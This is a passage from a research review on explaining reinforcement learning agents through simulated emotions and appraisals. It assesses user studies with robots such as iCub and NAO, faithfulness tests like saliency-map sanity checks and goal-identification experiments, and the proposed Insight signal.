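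Programmers gave these agents their goals and the rules for acting on them. The agents did not learn, and they had no action values or TD errors. This makes it much easier to tell what an emotion is about. The diabetes robot's fear is about low blood sugar because the agent stores that belief in words, whereas a Q-learning agent stores only numbers. Moerland and his co-authors had to search a model of possible futures to find out what their agents feared.

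Kaptein also had online participants watch videos of either a robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation, and then explain the behaviour in their own words. They often cited emotions, only slightly less for the robot than for the human, but feelings hardly came up in the interviews about the frozen lake. The situations probably account for much of the difference, since Kaptein's videos showed distress and the lake videos showed an agent practising a task. If so, people may find emotion words natural for some robot behaviour but odd for a learning agent's routine choices.

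### A trial with children

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, tested emotional explanations with 48 children aged 6 to 14 who had type 1 diabetes. Each child used an app with a virtual robot for two and a half to three months. The robot asked quiz questions, gave tips and suggested activities such as watching a video. The children alternated between three conditions, in which the robot explained itself in terms of goals, in terms of emotions, or not at all.

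A goal explanation might begin "I want you to learn" and name a useful skill, such as recognizing low blood sugar. The emotional version began with words like "I would be happy for you if you learn". The researchers expected explanations to motivate the children. They counted how often children followed a suggestion, continued a quiz, asked for another tip or requested an explanation.

The only effect Kaptein and colleagues found went in the opposite direction, with children following the robot's suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. Emotional and goal explanations did not differ on any measure. The researchers found this surprising and left the cause to future research. One possible reason is that the app put the suggestion and its explanation in the same speech bubble, so the children had more to read before they could start.

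The trial provides little evidence about whether emotions make good explanations. The two styles differed only in the wording around the same goal, so it tested emotion as vocabulary but not the other two uses. It also measured motivation, and a child could fully understand an explanation and still prefer a different activity.

The explanations were not fully faithful either. An activity often served several learning goals, and the software mentioned one at random. That goal was a real benefit of the activity, but not necessarily the main reason for suggesting it. As Kaptein points out, this was good enough for measuring how explanations affect motivation. It would not be enough to show a child how the robot decides.

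### Explanations built from the user's appraisals

Somarathna, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *An Appraisal-Based Approach to Human-Centred Explanations*, use appraisal without giving the agent any emotions. They take 21 items from CoreGRID, a questionnaire based on Scherer's component process model, and group them into six dimensions:

- predictability and surprise
- relevance to goals
- valence, meaning whether an event is pleasant or harmful
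- urgency
- agency and causation
- fit with norms

A demonstration of the framework recommends meals to Sarah, an invented user who is busy and health-conscious. She writes that she is hungry and in a hurry, and asks for something that takes 15 minutes. A language model scores how well her profile and message match a statement for each appraisal dimension. Urgency, relevance and predictability score highest. The system then scores recipes on these dimensions, for example using cooking time and certain keywords for urgency, and recommends the best match. Finally, GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, writes an explanation based on the profile, the message, the main appraisals and the recipe.

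The appraisals therefore describe Sarah's situation, not the state of the system that makes the decision. "Urgent" means she has little time. This avoids the difficulty of computing urgency inside a learning agent, but the appraisals can't show what the system itself is pursuing.

The appraisal scores influence the recommendation because the system uses them to rank the recipes. An explanation that a dish was chosen because it is quick could therefore be true of the ranking. But GPT-4o writes the explanation freely, with instructions to link the choice to the main appraisals, and the framework doesn't check the result against the scores. GPT-4o could cite a recipe's familiarity as a reason even when predictability contributed nothing to its rank. Sarah can judge whether the explanation is plausible by whether it fits her evening, but she can't see whether the reasons in it decided the ranking.

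No users have tested the framework. Somarathna and colleagues used simulated data and compared their explanations with ones that GPT-4o wrote without the appraisals. They consider the appraisal-based explanations more personal and say that these increase trust, but they acknowledge that studies with real participants are still needed. In the version without appraisals, GPT-4o also chose the meal, so even if users preferred the appraisal-based version, it would be unclear whether they preferred the explanation or the meal.

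## Experiments on whether people understand the agent better

A few small studies have shown people emotional displays, usually on a robot that computes them while it learns. Most of the researchers wanted to know whether a display makes a robot's learning more transparent to its teacher, but they mainly asked whether the robot seemed lively, likeable or responsive. The answers record people's impressions of the robot. Measuring how well people understand it requires questions with right and wrong answers, such as which of two routes the robot rates higher.

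People's impressions of a robot can be useful, since someone who enjoys teaching it may teach it for longer. But a robot that moved its arms at random might also seem lively, so seeming lively does not show that people understand the robot's choices.

### Gaze, hesitation and facial expressions

In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020), 23 people taught a humanoid robot called iCub to point at five balls on a table in a particular order. Participants rated the robot's choices continuously with a joystick, from −100 to +100. In the "mechanical" session, the robot only pointed. In the "human-like" session, it looked at the ball it had chosen before pointing, and its face reacted to the TD error. When it was uncertain, it first moved its hand in mid-air as if thinking.

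Participants rated the human-like robot as more able to feel joy (p = .0001) and pleasure (p = .002). They also found it more like a person, more alive and more likeable. These ratings are all impressions, and believing that the robot can feel joy does not mean understanding it better, since its face only displayed a TD error.

The joystick data provided better evidence. In the mechanical session, people began giving feedback, on average, about halfway through the pointing movement. In the human-like session, they began while the robot was still only looking at the ball. People who rate a choice that early must have some idea of what it will be, so the display gave them some accurate information about the robot's next move.

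However, participants probably inferred the robot's intentions from its gaze and not from its emotions. A robot with a blank face that looked at the ball first might have received feedback just as early. Matarese and Sciutti credit the emotional response in their abstract, but in the paper they give gaze the main role and conclude that it was enough to reveal the robot's intentions. A third session with gaze alone would have shown whether the emotions made a difference. Gaze also shows only which ball the robot will choose next, not why or how highly it values that choice.

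While the robot hesitated with its hand in the air, people gave it negative feedback, which was slight when it was about to choose correctly and stronger when it was about to choose wrongly. The researchers suggest that people noticed the robot needed help and were trying to tell it something. If the software counted this feedback as part of the rating, the robot would have lost some reward for being unsure even when it was right.

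Matarese and three co-workers published a follow-up in 2021. Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues report in *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours* that its participants again preferred the expressive robot to the mechanical one, but misinterpreted its displays of doubt, which made the robot less transparent. Participants also took the robot's facial expressions as reactions to their feedback, although the expressions reflected its learning too.

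The second mistake is easy to make when a face displays the TD error. Suppose a robot expects a rating of 80 and receives 60. The error is −20, so the robot looks unhappy after being praised. Its teacher would need to know the expected rating to make sense of the expression.

### Separating reactions from certainty

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried to solve this problem by giving a robot two sets of emotions. The robot showed joy or sadness in response to the teacher's ratings, and these emotions carried no information about its learning. It showed hope or fear while pointing, to indicate how certain it was. The robot had to guess a secret code of two coloured balls, as in the board game Mastermind, and 28 people taught the robot by rating its attempts from −3 to 3. Half of them saw only joy and sadness, and the other half saw all four emotions. No group taught a robot without emotions.

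Hope and fear have an unusual meaning in this system. The robot shows hope about an action if the latest update changed the action's value by 10% or less, and fear if the change was larger. In the charger example, the value of turning left rose from 6 to 7.5, a 25% change, so this robot would have shown fear about an action that had just turned out better than predicted. Once its values settle, the robot always shows the strongest hope. In Broekens's theory, a fully trained robot in a predictable task has no hope, so someone who had learned to read one of these robots would misread the other.

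The results favoured the robot with four emotions, but no difference was significant at the usual 5% level:

| Measure | Joy and sadness only | All four emotions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had learned from their feedback | about 50% | 75% | .18 |
| Thought it knew what to do next | 64% | 78% | .65 |
| How well it met expectations (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | .07 |
| Average rating they gave the robot (−3 to 3) | 0.09 | 0.93 | .07 |

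Angelopoulos and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that it is difficult to draw definite conclusions from so few participants. They still report a slight increase in transparency, and they take the higher ratings as confirmation that people empathized more with the second robot. If people did rate the robot more kindly out of sympathy, that could be a drawback, because the robot learns from the ratings. A sympathetic teacher who gives a wrong guess 1 instead of −1 gives the robot worse information.

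The first question in the table does have a right answer, which is yes, because both robots learned from feedback. But since yes was correct for both robots, any display that made a robot look responsive would improve the scores. A test of understanding could have included a robot that ignored its teacher, to see whether people noticed.

Of the people who saw all four emotions, 43% changed their way of rating partway through, compared with 14% of the others (p = .1). The researchers suspected that transparency was the reason. One of these people began with generous ratings and then became stricter, explaining that positive reinforcement works between humans but not with robots. This change came from a misunderstanding, because the robot's learning rule used positive and negative ratings in the same way.

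### Teaching a robot three colours

In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) ran a more direct test of the case for showing emotions based on TD errors. By their account, an earlier study that showed people videos of a robot with such emotions was inconclusive about transparency, and the Naples experiment found only a slight increase in transparency.

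In one experiment, 61 adults taught the colours red, green and blue to NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. The participant named a colour, the robot lit up its eyes in one of the three colours, and the participant told it whether it was right. The robot learned by SARSA and explored less over time. Twenty people taught a robot without emotions, and another 20 taught one that showed joy, distress, hope and fear. For the remaining 21, the robot also said what its hope or fear was about, for example "I am hoping for red!"

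The robot showed joy only when the TD error was above 0.2, and distress only when it was below -0.2. If a correct colour earned 1 point, then with the experiment's learning rate of 0.5, the successive errors for getting red right would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The robot would show joy the first three times and then stop. Before asking for the next colour, it looked ahead to what it would do for each colour and showed the largest error it anticipated, as hope if positive and fear if negative.

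The robot expressed each emotion with a pose and a spoken phrase, such as "Oh no, it will go wrong" for fear. Lycklama à Nijeholt added the phrases after a pilot test suggested they would make the poses easier to recognize, according to the master's thesis behind the paper, *Is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning enhanced if the robot emotes its learning progress?* (2023).

Afterwards participants filled in two standard questionnaires, one on how humanlike, alive, likeable and intelligent the robot seemed and the other on their experience of using it. Neither showed a significant overall difference between the three groups (p = .239 and p = .120). Of the eight individual scales, only novelty differed significantly (p = .037). People found the robot with emotions more novel than the one without (average scores of 3.69 and 3.24 out of 5), while the robot that also explained its hopes and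 fears did not differ significantly from either. If there were no real effects and the eight scales were independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference would still be about one in three. The robots with emotions also seemed somewhat more alive, but the difference just missed significance (p = .052).

The scale closest to transparency was *perspicuity*, or how clear and easy to understand something is. The researchers discarded it because people's answers to its items hardly agreed with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement, was only .291, below the thesis's minimum of .60. Even a reliable score would have shown only how clear the robot *seemed*. The study did not test whether participants knew what the robot had learned. The researchers could easily have done this by stopping the lesson halfway, asking which colours the robot had already learned,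 and checking the answers against its action values.

Teaching and learning did not change either. The three groups needed similar numbers of attempts, and they were equally likely to waste one by asking for a colour the robot had already learned while others remained (p = .683). But the experiment left little room for an effect on learning, because the researchers had programmed the rewards in advance so that the robot could not mishear its teacher. As Lycklama à Nijeholt points out, participants could influence only the order of the colours. The order made little difference to what the robot learned, since it learned a separate response to each colour.

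Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that for simple tasks these emotions "do not help nor hurt", which is a little too strong. With about 20 people per group, a comparison between two groups has a good chance of detecting only large differences, of around 0.9 standard deviations. The results make a large effect on people's impressions unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

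### Three conditions for a fairer test

The researchers decided afterwards that their task had been unsuitable, and they propose three conditions for future experiments:

- The task must be complex enough that the teacher can't easily follow the whole process.
- The emotion must tell the teacher how to change the robot's actions for the better.
- The robot must act with some independence, so that the teacher has a reason to step in.

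The colour task met none of them. Anyone could see whether the robot's eyes were the right colour, so its distress at a mistake added nothing. Its fear of red didn't help the teacher either, because the robot still had to learn red. When planning the experiment, Lycklama à Nijeholt had considered that a teacher who correctly read the robot's fear of a colour might avoid that colour, and that the robot would then never learn it.

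In a better task, the teacher might see the robot's fear signal and steer it away from danger, or learn from its hope signal that it expects a reward where the teacher knows there is none. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens suggest counting how often the teacher intervenes constructively. This measures understanding more directly than a questionnaire does, but researchers also need to count unnecessary interventions, because someone who stops the robot at every step will catch all its mistakes without understanding it.

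### Do the emotions match people's expectations?

Some studies, such as Dai's study of simulated fear, test only whether a simulated emotion is plausible.

*Perspectives on the Connection of Psychological Models of Emotion and Intelligent Machines* (Feldmaier, 2018), a doctoral thesis from Munich, compares a robot's simulated emotions with the ones people expect it to have. The simulated robot explores an office, mapping it and tracking its own position. It uses recognizable objects as landmarks, and some rooms have many while others have few or none. The software computes appraisals such as pleasantness, suddenness and familiarity, and averages them into two numbers, *valence* (how good or bad the robot's state is) and *arousal* (how calm or excited it is). The model should give the robot a higher valence and a lower arousal in a room full of landmarks than in a room with none.

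Survey participants first imagined being in a dark room, coming home from a walk and returning to a familiar place after a long absence. For each situation, they named the emotion they would feel and rated its valence and arousal. They then looked at plans of three rooms, each showing the robot's path and a different number of objects, and rated the feelings they would expect a service robot to express in each room. Feldmaier reports significant similarities between these expectations and the simulated emotions.

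The survey made agreement rather likely. The descriptions in the first part emphasized how many familiar objects there were, which is also one of the main things the model responds to. Feldmaier intended this part to prepare people for the second, so they may have transferred their own feelings to the robot. They also did not have to infer anything about the robot from a display, since they were supplying emotions for a situation they could see.

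Agreement of this kind can hide what the appraisals mean. Feldmaier's formula for the "predictability" of a situation gives its highest value when the robot is least certain of its position. This barely harms the arousal score, because uncertainty plausibly makes a robot more aroused. But if the robot reported its predictability to users, it would tell them the opposite of the truth, and a survey about valence and arousal could not reveal the error.

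### Asking people to identify an agent's goal

Researchers who explain learning agents without emotions have more often used questions with right answers, though not routinely. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. For their own study, the researchers trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly. Because the researchers had chosen the rewards, they knew the correct answer for each agent in advance.

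They showed 100 people moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. They also rated their confidence and how well the explanation had helped them understand the goal, both from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Felt understanding |
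|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, but with the descriptions they did barely better than chance. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the descriptions, yet only about 28% of those 220 answers were right. Their accuracy with the descriptions fell from 29% when they were unconfident to 21% when they were very confident, but with the videos it rose from 31% to 60%. Across all the explanations, Towers and colleagues found only a weak relation between confidence and accuracy. They found no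 relation between accuracy and how easy or understandable people considered an explanation, and they warn against judging explanations by such ratings.

The highlighted images consistently misled people. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to die, for instance, people most often thought it wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suspect that people and neural networks consider different parts of the screen important for the same goal.

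The reward forecasts are the closest thing in this study to an appraisal signal, because hope and fear also concern what an agent expects. From the forecasts, people identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, since it was the only one that expected negative rewards. Their accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%, so they could tell whether an agent expected something good or bad, but could hardly tell which good thing it expected. A hopeful face would probably have the same limitation, because it gives even less detail than a list of 40 expected rewards.

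The study also shows why a high score on one goal can be misleading. With descriptions of the next action, people correctly identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they answered "survive" to 144 of the 400 questions (36%), whatever the agent was doing. Guessing "survive" at that rate would have been right about the surviving agent 36% of the time, so most of the score may reflect a preference for that answer.

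### Finding the cause of a failure

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) had a much more positive result. Its agents made coffee in a simple video game, following invented recipes with ingredients such as lava so that common sense would not help. The researchers trained the agents in a kitchen that never changed. Then they removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agents failed or took an inefficient route.

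All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four still images from it. For 37 of them, each still came with a second image showing what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. These images were generated by a *reverse world model*, which predicts what the situation must have been before an action, rather than what will follow it, as an ordinary world model does. Participants then had to identify the cause of the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases for what had happened to it, so they had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

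| What the researchers changed | Correct with the extra images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unimportant object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All these differences are statistically significant, and people with the extra images took no longer to answer. They were also more satisfied (p ≈ .004), trusted the agent more (p ≈ .03) and found the task less demanding (p ≈ .0001). Impressions and understanding therefore improved together in this study. But Singh and colleagues compared the groups separately on each measure and do not report whether the people who found the causes were also the most satisfied. Their results are compatible with those of Towers and colleagues, because a good explanation can raise both accuracy and satisfaction even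 though high satisfaction doesn't show that an explanation is good.

The comparison may also exaggerate what people learned about the agent. The extra images were based on the kitchen as it was during training, so people could find the cause by spotting the difference between two pictures. The other group never saw the original kitchen. An ordinary photograph of it, with no information about the agent, might have helped them nearly as much. Giving a third group such a photograph would show how much the agent's own expectations added.

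To explain a failure, an appraisal of expectedness would need to identify what was unexpected, as these images do. A surprised face would have shown participants only that something in the kitchen was not as the agent expected, which they already knew because their task was to find out what had gone wrong. To answer correctly, they needed the attribution, meaning the particular object that was missing or out of place.

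### The same test for appraisal signals

None of the studies of emotional robots asked people to identify a goal or a preference and then checked the answer. Such a test could use two versions of the charger robot that look identical and both drive through the short passage to the charger. One would earn 10 points at the charger, and the other would earn 10 points for passing the window on the way. Participants would watch a clip of one robot and say which reward it is after, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

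If the robots show joy when the TD error is positive, the first will look joyful at the charger and the second at the window, but only while they are learning. People's accuracy should be high for clips from early in training and fall to 50% for fully trained robots. If the robots show hope equal to the state value, people should still be able to tell the trained robots apart. As they enter the passage, the first robot's hope rises from 9 to 10, and the second's falls from 10 to 0 once it has passed the window.

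In a second task, participants would say whether each of two robots is taking the route it considers best. Both turn right into the long corridor. The first does so because it still undervalues the short passage, while the second values left at 9 and right at 7.29 but turns right to explore. The usual TD error is zero for both, so a display based on it should not help people tell them apart. If the designer instead measures the error against the value of the best action at the junction, the first robot's error is still zero, but the second's is 7.29 − 9 = −1.71, which it displays as distress.

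The second display contains the answer, but people may misread it. They will score above 50% if they take distress to mean that the robot knows a better route, and below 50% if they take it to mean that the robot is lost and needs help, as people seem to have done with iCub's hesitation. A questionnaire about how expressive or likeable the robot was would not distinguish these outcomes.

The experiment would need at least four groups, shown either no display, the true display, the same expressions shuffled between clips, or the action values as plain numbers. The shuffled display looks as lively as the true one but carries no information about the clip. If it raised people's confidence and not their accuracy, the researchers would know how much of the confidence came from liveliness alone. The group given numbers would show how well people can do when they have the relevant information. Everyone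 would rate their confidence after each answer so the researchers could check whether confident answers were more often right.

Such an experiment could be small. Each group would need to give about 170 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% correct. Fifteen people answering 12 questions each would give 180 answers, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 30 or 40 people per group would be safer.

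## Testing whether a signal is true of the agent

Before researchers show a display to people, they can check whether it is true of the agent. Such a check needs no participants, because the evidence is inside the agent. Research on explaining machine-learning models suggests four tests:

- *Source:* the software computes the signal from quantities that the agent uses when it learns or chooses.
- *Prediction:* the signal predicts the agent's choices in new situations.
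- *Intervention:* changing the quantity behind the signal changes the agent's behaviour in the way the label implies.
- *Contrast:* agents with different training give different signals.

Suppose the trained charger robot displays a hope for each route equal to that route's action value, 9 for left and 7.29 for right. The display passes the source test because the robot chooses by these numbers. It passes the prediction test if the robot also takes the more hopeful route at junctions the designer never looked at. For the intervention test, a researcher lowers the stored value of left to 6. The hope for left should fall, and the robot should turn right. For the contrast test, the researcher compares this robot with the one rewarded at the window, whose hope should drop once it passes the window.

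A designer could instead have wired the robot's face to a camera that measures the robot's distance from the charger. On ordinary trips this face would look almost as convincing. But it would still smile at the left route after the researcher had lowered that route's value, and it would smile the same way on the robot whose only goal is to pass the window.

A signal can pass one test and fail another. Prasad's "novelty" is computed directly from the agent's action probabilities, but it measures decisiveness rather than novelty. In the intervention test, changing a read-out signal has no effect on the agent, so the researcher has to change the quantity the signal is computed from. With a driving signal, the researcher can change the signal itself, as Prasad did with the anxiety penalty.

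### Randomizing what a model has learned

The best-known contrast tests come from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They studied maps that highlight which pixels supposedly drove an image classifier's decision. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a second network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

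When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers, simple gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, however many layers they randomized. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training or access to the network. Such a map looks convincing because a bird's outline is a sensible thing to highlight in a picture of one.

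A third method, integrated gradients, gave a mixed result. The bird was still recognizable after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixels changed, so pixels that had counted towards the classification could now count against it. The ranking of pixels by signed importance stopped resembling the original almost at once, while the ranking by absolute importance still resembled it. An explanation that discards the sign can therefore hide a large change in the model.

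Later research complicated these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed the checks when each image contained several objects and the task determined which one mattered. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) compared randomization with occlusion, in which researchers cover parts of an image and measure the effect on the classification. Guided backpropagation did much better than simple gradients on the occlusion test.

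Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disagreements are to be expected, because requiring an explanation to match the model leaves open what is being claimed and which comparisons would test it. Some tests keep only the inputs the explanation highlights and check whether the model gives the same answer. Others delete those inputs and check whether the answer changes. Suppose a robot goes to its charger because its battery is low and its owner has told it to, and either reason would have been enough. An explanation that cites only the battery passes the first kind of test, since the robot still goes when the order is deleted. It fails the second kind, since the robot also goes when the battery reading is deleted and the order is kept. Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests can rank the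 same two explanations in opposite orders. They deal with highlighted inputs, but a test of an emotional display also has to start from what the emotion word is meant to convey.

### Tests on learning agents

Researchers were slow to apply such checks to reinforcement learning. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how people used saliency maps to explain agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They tested such explanations by changing Atari games and observing whether the agents responded as the explanations implied. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) noted that nobody had yet measured and compared how faithful different saliency maps are to Atari agents.

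According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers now commonly remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. If the explanation is a simplified policy, they can count how often it chooses the same action as the original policy, as *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) does. This tests how well the explanation predicts the agent's actions, but a high score is easy to get when the agent mostly does the same thing. For example, if a robot drives straight ahead in 90% of situations, the explanation "it always drives straight ahead" scores 90% but gets every turn wrong.

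*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest change in a situation that would make the agent act differently, and maps the surrounding situations in which its action stays the same. It searches using the agent's own policy, so it doesn't rely on a simplified copy. Comparing stages of training showed the policy developing from erratic to stable.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) combine prediction, intervention and contrast in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They trained three agents to play the open-world game Crafter, rewarding one for progress towards diamonds, rewarding another for collecting items, and penalizing the third for attacking monsters. Language models then explained the agents' decisions in 41 scenarios. To score an explanation, a language model derived five predictions from it, each naming a change to the scene and the action the agent would then take. The researchers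 made each change and ran the agent to see whether the prediction was correct.

| How the explanation was written | Predictions that came true | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| By a language model without explanation tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| With explanation tools but no checking | 17% | 0.99 |
| With tools, then reflection and rewriting | 18% | 0.96 |
| With tools, then a check of each claim against the agent | 46% | 0.97 |

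Fluency was almost unrelated to accuracy, and asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely helped. The improvement came from testing the claims on the agent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that each explanation was tested on its own predictions, so simple explanations may have had easier tests. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the better explanations help people understand the agents.

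They also tested explanations of ordinary classifiers, for example one that predicts diabetes. The language model without tools scored 74%, compared with 70% for the checked explanations and 50% for guessing. It scored this well because the classifiers behaved roughly as general knowledge would suggest. A contrast test therefore works best with agents whose goals an observer wouldn't expect. The four Ms. Pacman agents that Towers and colleagues trained, one of which tries to die, would suit a test of an emotional display well. If a computer program can't use the signals to identify which agent is playing, a person can't learn the agent's goal from them either.

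### The Insight signal

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, propose a signal for robots that learn from human teachers. It addresses a misunderstanding they call "absence of learning", in which a teacher sees a robot fail or explore and concludes that it is broken or not learning. They identified this misunderstanding in the answers from *Can you see how I learn?* and in 204 statements about how people would teach. Some observers mistook exploration for randomness, some overlooked gradual progress, and others thought the robot had the wrong priorities, such as giving too much weight to avoiding furniture.

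Hilpert and colleagues set five criteria for a signal of this kind:

- *Relevance:* it addresses a misunderstanding that researchers have observed in teachers.
- *Interpretability:* it corresponds to something people grasp intuitively, in this case an "Aha!" moment.
- *Faithfulness:* it reflects an evaluation that is part of the agent's learning.
- *Scalability:* it captures learning over short or long periods in any task.
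- *Generalizability:* it uses standard parts of reinforcement learning, so designers can add it to many kinds of agent.

Their signal, Insight, is the average size of the TD error over the last N steps, ignoring whether each error was positive or negative:

Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

They used N = 5, so a single error of 1 among zeros gives an Insight of 0.2 for five steps. The averaging makes the signal from a momentary error last long enough for a person to notice, but the robot may be several squares from where the error occurred before the signal ends.

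The researchers tested Insight on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8-by-8 grid with two patches of dirt. The robot earned 0.5 points for cleaning each patch and 1 point for reaching the exit, and lost 1 point for breaking a vase. It used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, and initially explored on 10% of its steps. They ran the simulation with five random seeds, each for 300 episodes (attempts at the task).

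In early episodes, Insight rose after every reward or penalty, in proportion to its size. Once the robot had settled on a route, Insight's peak moved back from the exit towards the start, just as the charger robot's joy signal had moved from the charger to the entrance of the passage. The robot was still learning on squares that gave no reward themselves.

Insight's highest peaks came in the first 2,400 steps of training, before the robot began to collect rewards noticeably faster. Its rate of reward levelled off at about step 2,500, but Insight kept rising and falling, with smaller and smaller peaks. So the robot was still revising its values after its behaviour had stopped improving, which a teacher couldn't have seen from its movements.

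Hilpert and colleagues also compared Insight across events. Bare floor produced some Insight, dirt and the exit produced distinguishable amounts, and vases produced by far the most. Late in training, Insight had nearly disappeared everywhere except at the vases.

The evaluation involved no people. It shows that Insight behaves as its designers intended, but they say experiments are still needed to find out whether teachers understand it or teach differently because of it.

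### What Insight reports

Insight does well on the source test because the agent learns from its TD errors. However, the paper describes the robot as a Q-learning agent but prints the error formula for SARSA, which uses the value of the agent's next action instead of the value of the best one. If the software followed the printed formula, an exploratory step could produce Insight from an error that the robot never learned from.

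The signal measures learning, not preference. A fully trained robot that prefers the charger and one that prefers to pass the window both have an Insight of zero, provided nothing unexpected happens. Even during training, Insight doesn't show which action the robot now rates higher or lower. An error of 3 reversed the charger robot's preference when it first turned left, but an error of 1.5 on the next visit changed only its values.

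Hilpert and colleagues suggest that Insight could warn a teacher of a coming change in strategy. The early peaks fit this, but TD errors are usually largest early in a fixed task anyway. A prediction test would check whether the robot changes its preferred action on a square more often after a peak there than on other squares at the same stage of training.

The absolute value causes a different problem. Hilpert and colleagues use it because the agent can learn as much from a disappointment as from a pleasant surprise. But they also define an "Aha!" moment as the sudden recognition of a solution after being stuck, and this robot's Insight is highest when it breaks a vase. Suppose a second robot gained a point for breaking a vase instead of losing one. If both robots started with all their values at zero, they would show the same Insight at the first vase, although one would learn to avoid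 vases and the other to seek them. The display looks the same for both because it leaves out the sign, as with the bird in the saliency maps.

Insight does not exactly measure learning, either, because it leaves out the learning rate. If a fault sets the learning rate to zero, the values never change, so every collision and every arrival at the exit keeps producing a full-size error. In the long run, a robot that can't learn would then show more Insight than a healthy one. Hilpert and colleagues hope that observers could use the signal to tell whether a robot is consolidating what it knows or malfunctioning. Observers would have to check whether the signal fades, since its size could mislead them. Multiplying the error by the learning rate, as Zhang and colleagues did for relevance, would at least give the faulty robot an Insight of zero.

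### When chance looks like learning

The delivery robot shows another way for Insight to stay high without any learning. On the short route, the trained robot's errors of 3 for a delivery and −27 for a breakage average zero, but their average size is not zero:

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 27 = 5.4

If each delivery counts as one step, Insight is 3 after five successful deliveries and 7.8 when the last five include one breakage. It will average 5.4 for as long as the robot works, although the robot has nothing left to learn about the route. The charger robot's error was only 3 on the left turn that corrected its mistaken preference.

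Hilpert and colleagues mention no random outcomes in the cleaning task, so their simulations were unlikely to reveal this problem. Engineers already know it from *prioritized experience replay*, a technique in which an agent stores its experiences and relearns more often from those with a large absolute TD error. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues tested this technique in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), using five options that all gave 2 points on average but whose rewards varied by different amounts. The agent kept returning to the most variable option and neglected the most reliable one. In a small grid with random rewards near the start and a larger, reliable reward at the end, it relearned too often from the random rewards.

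Carrasco-Davis and colleagues separate the uncertainty that more learning could remove, E, from the randomness that will always remain, A. They then rank experiences by:

½ · log(1 + E / A)

For the fully trained delivery robot, E is zero, so this measure is zero too. Agents that used this measure had a higher median score across 57 Atari games than agents that used the absolute TD error. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) tries a simpler correction, in which the agent estimates the average TD error in a situation instead of using the latest one. The delivery robot's positive and negative errors would cancel in that average.

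Either measure would suit the name "Insight" better in a world with chance outcomes. But both require additional estimates, and the Atari agents needed ten sets of predictions to get theirs. Using either would make Insight less simple, and simplicity is one of its main attractions.

### The "trauma" at the vases

Hilpert and colleagues describe the lasting signal at the vases as a "trauma" pattern. They write that it suggests the robot remembers collisions as much more traumatic than positive events, though they caution against taking the word literally. They also give the simpler explanation that the robot avoids vases and so rarely has a chance to reduce its errors there.

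The arithmetic favours the simpler explanation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed outcome, the error shrinks by a tenth on each visit. For an outcome that is initially 1 point better or worse than predicted, this gives:

| Number of visits | Size of the latest error | Average size so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
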